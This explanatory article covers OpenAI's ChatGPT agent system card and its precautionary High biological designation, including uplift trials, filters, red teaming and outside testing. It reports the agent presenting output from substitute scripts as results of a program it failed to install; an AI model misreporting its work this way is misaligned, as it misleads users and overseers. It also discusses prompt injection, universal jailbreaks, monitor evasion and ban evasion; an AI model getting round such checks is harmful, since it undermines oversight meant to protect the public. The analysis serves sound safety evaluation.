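# OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent System Card (July 2025) and Its High Biological Designation

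## The product, the card and the High threshold

ChatGPT agent was an AI system that the American company OpenAI released on 17 July 2025. It could carry out long tasks for a user by searching the web, operating websites and running code, then return a finished report or spreadsheet. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) came out the same day. A system card is a developer's published report on the safety tests and safeguards of a model or product. As a precaution, OpenAI for the first time treated a launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, a level that requires the company to have special safeguards in place before release.

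The agent combined two earlier OpenAI products. Deep research worked through many online sources in sequence and wrote long reports. Operator controlled a remote web browser from screenshots, clicking buttons and filling in forms. OpenAI added a terminal, a text interface in which the agent could run code and analyse data, and Connectors, which linked it to a user's own files and applications, such as Google Drive. The terminal had limited network access, and at launch it could download little beyond images and certain datasets, such as official government ones. The underlying model belonged to the same family as o3, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) from earlier in 2025, and OpenAI used o3 as the baseline for most of the tests in the card. The product is no longer available, and OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT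 Work for longer tasks.

### What High means

The term High comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for measuring capabilities that could cause severe harm and deciding what safeguards they require. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the first version to December 2023. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, was in force when ChatGPT agent launched.

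The policy covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI leaves smaller harms to its other safety work. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A capability qualifies only if OpenAI can identify a plausible path from it to severe harm and can measure progress along that path. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

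In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is a narrower group than the general public. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the same person could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. A model can therefore reach High even if rival models already offer as much help. The threshold covers only threats that already exist, and OpenAI's concern is that terrorists and other non-state groups could use them to attack more often. OpenAI gives no figure for how much help counts as meaningful, so borderline cases depend largely on judgement.

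The next threshold up is Critical. A model reaches it if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A model also reaches it if, once someone connects it to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI says such a novel threat could kill millions of people. Its policy is to halt further development of a model at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

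Although the category includes chemistry, OpenAI relies on biological tests to decide whether a model has reached either threshold, because biological threats are potentially more severe. The safeguards still have to cover both biological and chemical threats. Relying on biological tests saves effort, but it could miss a model that is dangerous only in chemistry.

When a model reaches High, OpenAI has two obligations. Before releasing the model outside the company, it must have safeguards against misuse that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable damage, that only trustworthy people have access, or some combination of these. It must also secure the model, including during development. A thief who copied the model could run it without OpenAI's monitoring, so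 the company requires strict limits on staff access, encryption, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits, among other controls.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, still relies on version 2, and the company had not announced any change to the biological and chemical thresholds by then.

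### How OpenAI decides

The framework covers any release that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. That includes new frontier models, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and significant new features for an existing model. A product can therefore be covered because of its tools, even if its model is similar to an older one.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. Before running each test, it sets an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers try to draw out as much capability as a determined attacker could. They use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and usually a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI still regards the scores as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to prompt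 or equip the same model. In the card for ChatGPT agent, it published scores and, for several tests, human experts' results, but it left out the indicative thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agent crossed any of them.

Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across OpenAI who review the evidence and recommend capability levels and safeguards. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for more evidence through what OpenAI calls deep dives: laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations, or red teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave).

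The decision on a model's capability level reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how far the SAG trusts the tests, rather than a formula applied to test scores. OpenAI's listed options for the SAG do not include treating a doubtful case as High, though the list is open-ended. Under the policy, however, staff are to begin work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. The precautionary decision on ChatGPT agent is consistent with that instruction.

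In a second document, the Safeguards Report, staff set out how the planned release could cause severe harm, match each route to harm with particular safeguards, give evidence that those safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. The SAG reads this report alongside the Capabilities Report and can recommend release, ask for further testing, or propose stricter conditions. It also considers other companies' models. If a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

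The SAG only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on every launch and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the SAG's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership and can demand reports and reverse decisions. The framework provides for outside experts and testers, but they have no vote, so the independence of the process depends heavily on the committee.

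OpenAI states that the SAG recommended treating the ChatGPT agent launch as High in biology and chemistry and found the safeguards sufficient. The company published a summary of the Safeguards Report but withheld details that might help attackers.

### Results outside biology

In the other two tracked categories, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, the agent performed much like o3, and OpenAI did not treat it as High in either. The cybersecurity tests included more than 100 public, competition-style hacking puzzles. With twelve attempts at each, the agent did slightly better than o3 on college-level puzzles and slightly worse on high-school and professional ones. OpenAI also asked models to break into two simulated computer networks. None succeeded unaided or with hints, but the agent, o3 and the smaller o4-mini all did when given part of the solution code. For self-improvement, OpenAI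 asked the agent to reproduce code changes by its own engineers and replicate published AI research, among other tasks, and found no gain over earlier models. Web access did not help with the replication task, even though code from the papers was online. The agent did improve on o3 in ordinary content safety, giving safe answers more often in all eleven categories of a demanding set of conversations about subjects such as hate, extremism and self-harm.

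The weaker results came from prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides hostile instructions in a web page or other material that the agent will read. In tests of the visual browser, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of cases, against 89% for the version of Operator that ran on o3. It did worse when the instructions told it to leak data. It resisted 78% of attempts to extract information already in the conversation, against 80% for the o3 version of Operator, and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first, against 75%. The agent also had more tools at once than Operator did. These figures are for the model alone. OpenAI added automated monitors and switched off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not steal data from it. On sensitive sites such as email and banking, the agent paused whenever the user stopped watching. OpenAI also trained it to ask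 for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as sending an email. It did so in 91% of relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in every test involving a financial transaction. Resistance has since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 99.79% for that model, though on a different set of attacks.

### The approach to the threshold

OpenAI had rated its earlier models below High in biology when it released them. Until the spring of 2025, it argued that they were safe largely because their capabilities were limited. In its April framework, the company wrote that these limitations had given it confidence, and that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological risks even without safeguards. It added that systems able to create such risks would arrive soon.

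On 18 June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) gave a more specific warning that the company expected upcoming models to reach High. It said that o3 remained below the threshold, although o3 and many other current models already had early versions of the planned safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that the coming models might enable even people with no scientific background to create dangerous agents. This went further than the framework, which describes novices as having some relevant training.

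OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. It was investing in studies of how well novices perform harmless substitute tasks in a laboratory, which would test the threshold more directly than written questions do. It chose to add safeguards while that research continued, arguing that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent 29 days after the announcement.

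## What the capability tests showed and why OpenAI chose precaution

In OpenAI's biological tests, ChatGPT agent performed similarly to o3, with its clearest gains on tasks that involved searching many sources. OpenAI ran most of these tests on a helpful-only version, but novices in one experiment used a version with safeguards on.

### Written questions

OpenAI used four sets of written questions. It developed the broadest set with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents. Its questions required long answers about five stages in making a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. An earlier OpenAI model graded the answers, after OpenAI had checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's. ChatGPT agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI gives no human score for comparison, so the result shows only that the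 models could find and combine some relevant information at each stage.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, supplied 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The agent did no better on these than earlier models. Every model OpenAI tested beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI had not rated High. Beating that average therefore cannot be enough to reach the High threshold.

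The agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model in the comparison on a test of laboratory procedures. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse and removed the answer options. Each question described a common published procedure containing a serious error, along with the result of following it, and asked for a correction. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided the baseline. The agent scored below both their median score of 42% and their consensus score of 54%. OpenAI had previously published a score of 43% for o3, which would have beaten the median, but lowered it after further work to exclude answers that the model might have found online. If a change of method can move a model from above the expert median to below it, small differences on this test deserve little weight.

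OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific also wrote multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up from colleagues or by doing the work. They never published the questions, so the models could not have looked up the answers. Every model beat the 63% scored by a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none exceeded the expert consensus score of 80%. The models did well on knowledge, but the test did not measure whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

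### Testing by outside experts

Eight members of SecureBio's AI team tested the helpful-only agent through ChatGPT. They found it about as capable as o3, except on tasks where it helped to find and analyse many sources. For several tests they chose hard questions, which o3 answered correctly in at most three of ten attempts, and control questions, which o3 always got right. On the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of specialist troubleshooting, the agent could answer the ten control questions but failed the fifteen hard ones, much like o3.

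The agent's best result came on World-Class Biology, a set of questions so specialised that only a few scientists could answer them. SecureBio picked ten that depended on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The gain is substantial, but the sample is so small that a model with o3's average 15% chance on each question would still get four or more right about one time in twenty. Choosing questions that o3 tended to fail also favoured any other model in the comparison.

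A change in the product disrupted two more comparisons. SecureBio had chosen ten questions on human pathogens and ten on molecular biology, but during testing the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3 on both sets, though those scores probably understate what the full agent could do.

On practical computer tasks, the agent's code for designing DNA fragments almost always got a perfect score. The agent partly succeeded in a test of whether it could get around a control on access to pathogens, and avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models. It failed to install a protein-design program, wrote substitute scripts, and presented their output as the program's results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures. Two virologists who questioned the agent for about ten hours found its citations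 more accurate than those of earlier models, and it could handle background research, experimental design and practical advice in a single session. SecureBio concluded that the agent's research ability gave it some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user. However, SecureBio's Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, called the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question.

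OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. On average it matched a subject-matter expert at retrieving and explaining information, but it was weaker at tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical faults. They thought it could most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgement, while less experienced users would still lack practical skills. The agent also made errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The specialists were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. Their ratings are informed opinions, and there was no control group to show how the same users would have done without the agent.

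A separate exercise tested whether the model reached the Critical threshold, which includes help with designing novel threats. Experts from Signature Science, a national security contractor, designed scenarios and rated the model's responses before OpenAI added safeguards. They rated no session Critical. The model could summarise published work well, but they found no significant uplift in designing feasible and dangerous new threats.

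### The experiment with novices

OpenAI came closest to testing the High threshold directly in an experiment with people who had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, but not biology. After at least a day to get used to the agent, each person took two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one with only search engines and other non-AI resources. One quiz was about the toxin abrin and the other about anthrax, and each had 10 to 15 long-answer questions. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete responses.

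| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent | Effect size, d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.03 (−0.48 to 0.41) |

The effect sizes are calculated from the averages and 95% confidence intervals that OpenAI published. The measure used, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. For abrin, the published intervals and group sizes imply standard deviations of about 13.5 points without the agent and 27.9 with it. The pooled figure is 22.7, and dividing the 5.8-point difference by it gives a d of 0.26.

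OpenAI designed the experiment to detect a d of 0.6, which it called a large effect, and then tested whether the true effect was greater than that. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, which provide no evidence of an effect above 0.6 but do not show that the agent had no effect. The abrin interval runs from a small loss to slightly above 0.6, so a large effect is unlikely, but the result is easily compatible with a moderate one. In percentage points, the agent could plausibly have lowered the average abrin score by 3 or raised it by 15. OpenAI later cited the experiment as evidence that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". That is correct in the statistical sense, but the groups were too small to detect a moderate gain reliably.

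The participants also used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards on. Refusals and blocked answers could have lowered their scores, so the experiment measures how useful the product was with safeguards, not the model's raw capability. OpenAI presented it as a test of its safeguards and acknowledged that it was an imperfect substitute for real conditions. An hour is also far shorter than the weeks or months that OpenAI expects a real attacker to need. Because OpenAI excluded biologists, some participants may have had less relevant training than the framework's definition of a novice requires.

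### Later trials

In 2026, two longer studies measured how much mid-2025 models helped novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used several AI models, including o3, and others used only the internet. AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The study's main result was an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts using only the internet averaged 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

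These gains are far larger than those in OpenAI's quizzes. Zhang and colleagues gave participants more time and a choice of models, and 89.6% of those with AI reported no difficulty getting past safeguards. Any of these differences, or the choice of questions, could explain the gap. Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, though each answered many questions. AI gave no advantage on a long virology task for which everyone had received the key research paper, so AI may have helped partly by finding the right source.

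The effect was much weaker in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for Active Site, a research organisation, between June and August 2025. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without the companies' safety classifiers (automated filters for dangerous content). The models included o3, but the paper does not list ChatGPT agent.

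Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through most procedures. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

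Too few people finished for the trial to measure success on the whole sequence well. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), it still provides better evidence about physical work than earlier laboratory studies, which had eight or ten participants. Small trials remain in use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes a planning exercise for novices that involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result.

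One explanation for the contrast is that AI helps more with analysis than with physical execution, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests. Bad advice also contributed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the trial's transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio and the research institute RAND. One task required participants to choose DNA fragments before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on step could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes, so the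 trial may understate how much newer systems could help.

Researchers also disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks and that only expert judgement takes years. The trial's cell culture results support them, since even participants without AI did better than Hong and colleagues had expected. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, despite having a fully equipped laboratory, so combining skills may be much harder than learning them individually.

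### The argument for precaution

None of the 2026 results existed when OpenAI made its decision. The company argued that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that ChatGPT agent was somewhat better. Each recent improvement might look minor by itself, but together they could carry a model over the threshold. This reasoning addresses a weakness in comparing each model only with the one before it, because a developer could find no worrying jump at any step and still end up with a dangerous system.

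The agent improved on laboratory procedures and literature searches but not on virology troubleshooting, so OpenAI's argument depends heavily on how close its earlier models already were to the threshold. Outsiders cannot check that without a published numerical cut-off.

That invites the objection that OpenAI should have drawn the line earlier. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and still placed it below High in June. If the main concern was expert-level advice, o3 could already provide it, and the agent did no better than o3 on SecureBio's hard questions from the same test. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, went further, concluding that existing models could already guide motivated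 users in developing biological weapons.

A high test score does not show whether a model meets the threshold, which concerns what a novice can achieve with its help. Novices often lack a specialist's ability to ask the right questions and recognise wrong answers. The Active Site trial offers some support for OpenAI's rating of o3, since novices with access to that model and several others did not complete significantly more of the core work than those without them. But the same reasoning applies to ChatGPT agent. The published evidence gives a reason to worry about both models and only a modest reason to put them on opposite sides of the threshold. The agent's ability to search and combine sources is the most likely meaningful difference between them.

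OpenAI staff defended the decision by arguing that the risk was serious enough to act on without proof. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* that the safety researcher Keren Gu acknowledged there was no definitive evidence but said OpenAI had activated the safeguards anyway. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that it would have been "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations". Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. Without safeguards, the agent could narrow the knowledge gap. Barak also rejected the view that models offered only what people could find by searching. Zhang and colleagues' results support Barak's position for computer-based tasks, but the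 evidence on laboratory skill is much weaker.

Good trials take a long time, which strengthens the case for acting early. METR, which helped run the Active Site study, reports that the study took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, while companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, partly because effective filters take months to develop. Stricter filters also block legitimate scientific questions. OpenAI could loosen them if later evidence proved reassuring, but it could not undo a biological attack.

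## The safeguards and OpenAI's own tests of them

Because OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, it had to argue that safeguards would prevent severe harm even if the model could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI claimed that users could not get that help, and that if some did, it would detect and stop them before they caused severe harm. It also claimed that its security controls reduced the risk of someone stealing a helpful-only version of the model.

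### The threat model

A threat model describes who might misuse a system, how they might do it, and where the developer could stop them. OpenAI developed its threat model with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, including experts from SecureBio. It covers two main pathways to harm. In the first, which defines the High threshold, the AI helps novices obtain or make a known biological threat and use it. In the second, the AI helps experts create, modify and use known threats. The High threshold does not cover the second pathway, but the specialists were concerned enough about it that OpenAI also addressed it before launch.

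OpenAI then mapped the stages by which someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and listed dozens of techniques. It called a step critical if failing at it would seriously delay or deter an attacker, if several kinds of attacker would have to take it, and if AI could be central to completing it. Staff also considered how attackers might get around the safeguards, for example by asking for information a little at a time, taking over someone else's account or spreading requests across several accounts.

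OpenAI concluded from this work that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. This matters because it would give the company time to notice and respond. OpenAI did not publish the detailed analysis behind this conclusion, and acknowledged that its threat model depends on assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort. Worsening relations between states, unexpectedly capable public models or changes in commercial laboratory services could all change the threat model.

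The threat model also shaped how OpenAI sorts biological content:

- **Weaponization** is help associated with making or using biological weapons that is unlikely to have any legitimate purpose.
- **High-risk dual use** is practical help with creating, altering, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. Vaccine researchers may need such help, but so might an attacker.
- **Low-risk dual use** is general scientific explanation that would not directly enable someone to do laboratory work or obtain materials.

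These classes concern biology, as do the filters that OpenAI built around them, and the company gave no separate test results for chemistry.

### The layers of protection

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for weaponization help and to avoid detailed, actionable answers on dual-use topics. In its June announcement, OpenAI had said the public would get high-level explanations that are useful to experts but lack enough detail for a novice to misuse. This default also denies legitimate researchers some of the practical help they want.

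A two-stage automated system checks all ChatGPT agent traffic in real time, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. First, a fast topical classifier flags text about biology. A slower model, the reasoning monitor, then classifies the response by content type and determines whether the user may see it. Because the monitor reads only flagged text, it cannot catch dangerous biological content that the classifier misses.

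OpenAI also scans conversations for signs that a user is trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers, including biological threat experts, identify offenders and ban their accounts. In extreme cases the company may notify the police.

A rapid repair team handles weaknesses that emerge after launch, especially universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a system to answer many kinds of forbidden requests. The team looks for them in user traffic, social media and reports from researchers. It confirms that an attack can be reproduced and that the safeguards missed it, then updates the filters or policies and decides whether to retrain the model.

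OpenAI offered researchers money to find such attacks. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got the agent to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success. Only invited researchers and successful applicants could take part, and testing began on 29 July 2025, twelve days after the product's release.

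Participants had to keep their prompts, results and communications confidential, and OpenAI appears never to have published the outcome. Secrecy keeps a working attack away from malicious users, but it prevents outsiders from learning whether anyone won or how much effort it took. OpenAI continued the approach with its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an ongoing private programme for its newer models and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

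OpenAI planned a trusted access programme for legitimate researchers that would give vetted customers detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking weaponization. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, this access was for selected institutions with service agreements. The later terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require organisations to prove their identity, keep to approved uses, guard against misuse by their own staff and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. In April 2026 OpenAI also limited access to its new life sciences models to selected enterprise customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

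OpenAI said it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft by restricting access to them, controlling what data can leave its systems and having teams watch for intruders and disloyal staff. It published no tests of these controls, so outsiders cannot judge whether they met the framework's High standard.

### Measuring the filters

OpenAI tested the model's training separately from the two filters. For the filters, it reported recall (the share of relevant items a filter catches) and precision (the share of flagged items that are relevant).

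| Safeguard | What OpenAI tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Prompts from biosafety PhDs trying to get forbidden help | 87.9% safe responses |
| Model training | Filtered borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe responses |
| Topical classifier | Biology and non-biology text, in a mix representing real traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Past jailbreaks and borderline dual-use cases | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

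The agent gave safe responses more often than o4-mini, which scored 77.9% on the experts' prompts and 90.5% on the production-like ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that o3 had scored 82.9% and 89.9% on the same two sets. Training had therefore made ChatGPT agent safer than either earlier model, but it still gave unsafe responses to about one in eight of the experts' prompts. OpenAI presented the filters as the protection for those cases.

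The classifier's figures measure how well it separates biology from other subjects, not how well it detects dangerous content, since most biology is harmless. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 95% of biological content, accepting that about a quarter of what it passed to the monitor would concern something else. Those mistakes matter little because the monitor makes the final decision.

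Mistakes by the monitor matter more. Biology experts labelled its test cases by hand, and OpenAI chose difficult ones, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. For every 100 dangerous items in the set, the monitor caught about 84 and wrongly flagged about 46 harmless ones. OpenAI accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous items, and acknowledged that the filters would sometimes block safe uses.

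If each layer fails independently, these figures give a rough estimate of how often a prompt would get past all of them. The model would give an unsafe response to 12.1% of the experts' prompts, and the two filters would catch about 80% of those responses (0.960 × 0.838), so roughly 2.4% of prompts would get through. Someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.976⁵⁰). With the model's failure rate on the production-like prompts, about 0.6% would get through, and the chance over 50 attempts would be about 26%.

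These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI measured each layer on different material. The monitor may do better on ordinary dangerous requests than on a test set built partly from its past failures, and the system has several chances to catch a problem during a conversation. But the layers may also fail together, since a disguised request that gets past the model might get past the monitor too. If the filters missed every unsafe response to the experts' prompts, the full 12.1% would get through. An attacker's attempts also aren't independent, because people learn from failure, and someone who found a universal jailbreak could reuse it on other questions until OpenAI fixed it.

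Even so, the calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on blocking alone, since a filter that stops nearly every attempt can still fail against someone who keeps trying. At a 2.4% success rate, an attacker would need about 42 attempts on average to succeed once, and the failures would give OpenAI many chances to spot the account. The safety case therefore depends heavily on how quickly OpenAI can identify and exclude persistent users.

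### Red teaming and the enforcement trial

OpenAI had sixteen people with biosafety-related PhDs attack a pre-release version that had the model's safety training and early versions of the filters. All sixteen had taken part in OpenAI's earlier biosafety red teaming. That experience was valuable because, as OpenAI had noted in June, most biologists do not know how to exploit AI models and most expert red teamers cannot judge whether a biological answer is dangerous.

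Each participant chose a scoring guide based on the threat model and tried to get as much of the information it listed as possible. A submission could combine several conversations, so the exercise could reveal harmful help that the agent gave in pieces. Participants made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and another 69 that they thought were safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent seemed too cautious.

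Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. The company said that before launch it had either fixed the problem in each case or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content. It did not say how many cases fell into each group. The breakdown matters because a fix means that a safeguard had failed, while allowed content means that the scoring guide had counted as dangerous something the policy permitted.

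Skilled participants in the campaign got worrying material out of an early version. About 9% of submissions were above the threshold, but this is not an attack success rate, because participants chose what to submit and OpenAI did not report how many attempts they made or how long they spent. Fixing the weaknesses they found made the product safer, but the fixes do not show how many others remained. OpenAI also used outside testers, including the research organisation FAR.AI and government institutes.

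OpenAI also used the red teaming to test its enforcement, sending the red teamers' traffic through its normal review process for two days. The system queued every active red teamer for high-risk human review, and staff then banned their accounts.

This is encouraging evidence that the process can catch people who make many dangerous requests in a short time. A careful attacker might ask fewer questions, mix them with ordinary work or divide them among several accounts. OpenAI did not report how many accounts it reviewed, how long the bans took or how often the same process flags innocent researchers. The Preparedness Framework suggests, but does not require, further tests such as measuring how long it takes to fix a new jailbreak and checking whether red teamers can create several accounts without detection. OpenAI published neither result for ChatGPT agent.

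### OpenAI's case for release

OpenAI argued that the safeguards were sufficient because an attacker would need prolonged access, and therefore probably a universal jailbreak. It expected such a jailbreak to be hard to find. People looking for one would risk being banned or reported to the police, and OpenAI expected to find and patch any jailbreak that became public.

OpenAI accepted that someone might find an unknown universal jailbreak after launch. Its argument is weakest if that person keeps the jailbreak secret. Neither social media monitoring nor the bounty would reveal it, so OpenAI would have to notice it in the user's traffic. Failed attempts might expose the attacker, but a jailbreak that got past the reasoning monitor could also make the conversation look harmless to other automated checks. The attacker might also need less time than OpenAI assumed, at least to gather information,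 though getting help with laboratory problems would still require repeated access.

OpenAI listed several other remaining risks. Experts disagree about which dual-use information is dangerous, so OpenAI's policy could allow some material that it should block, though the company considered excessive caution more likely. Users might also briefly see forbidden information in the agent's visible record of its work, even when the system blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought these fragments would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm. Organisations approved for trusted access might also have poor controls, a risk OpenAI planned to limit through vetting.

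Users could also collect dangerous information gradually, through questions that each looked harmless. OpenAI considered this risk low, citing its experiment with novices, but that experiment used hour-long quizzes, which could not measure what someone might assemble over weeks. The red-team campaign was more relevant because participants could combine several conversations, though OpenAI did not say whether any of the 16 submissions above its thresholds had done so.

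A banned user can open another account. OpenAI said it had measures to stop repeat offenders, including people using several accounts at once, but gave no details or test results in the system card. It later said in *Our commitment to community safety* that a ban may include closing the user's other accounts and taking steps to detect and stop new ones.

A case outside biology shows that these measures can fail and that a ban may not end a determined person's access. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who later carried out a violent attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that the person had also used a second account, despite a system for detecting repeat offenders. OpenAI discovered that account only after the attacker's name became public. One case does not show how often the system fails.

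OpenAI promised Canada that it would improve the detection system. In March 2026, it also began using a public bounty programme to invite researchers to report ways of evading bans (OpenAI, 2026). Identity checks could make new accounts harder to obtain, and the Preparedness Framework lists them as a possible safeguard, but OpenAI did not describe any for ordinary users of ChatGPT agent. Without them, a ban mainly delays an attacker and makes them do more work. How much protection a ban provides depends on whether OpenAI can recognise a returning attacker before they get the help they need.

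## What outside testers, reviewers and later launches showed

OpenAI has described attacks on ChatGPT agent's safeguards by three outside groups, each of which got through at least part of them. The groups were the research organisation FAR.AI and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### What the testers found

FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the biological safeguards. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which defeated some layers but never all. The safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring could undo much of the protection. FAR.AI still considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. OpenAI did not name those models or give their results, so outsiders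 cannot tell how large the advantage was.

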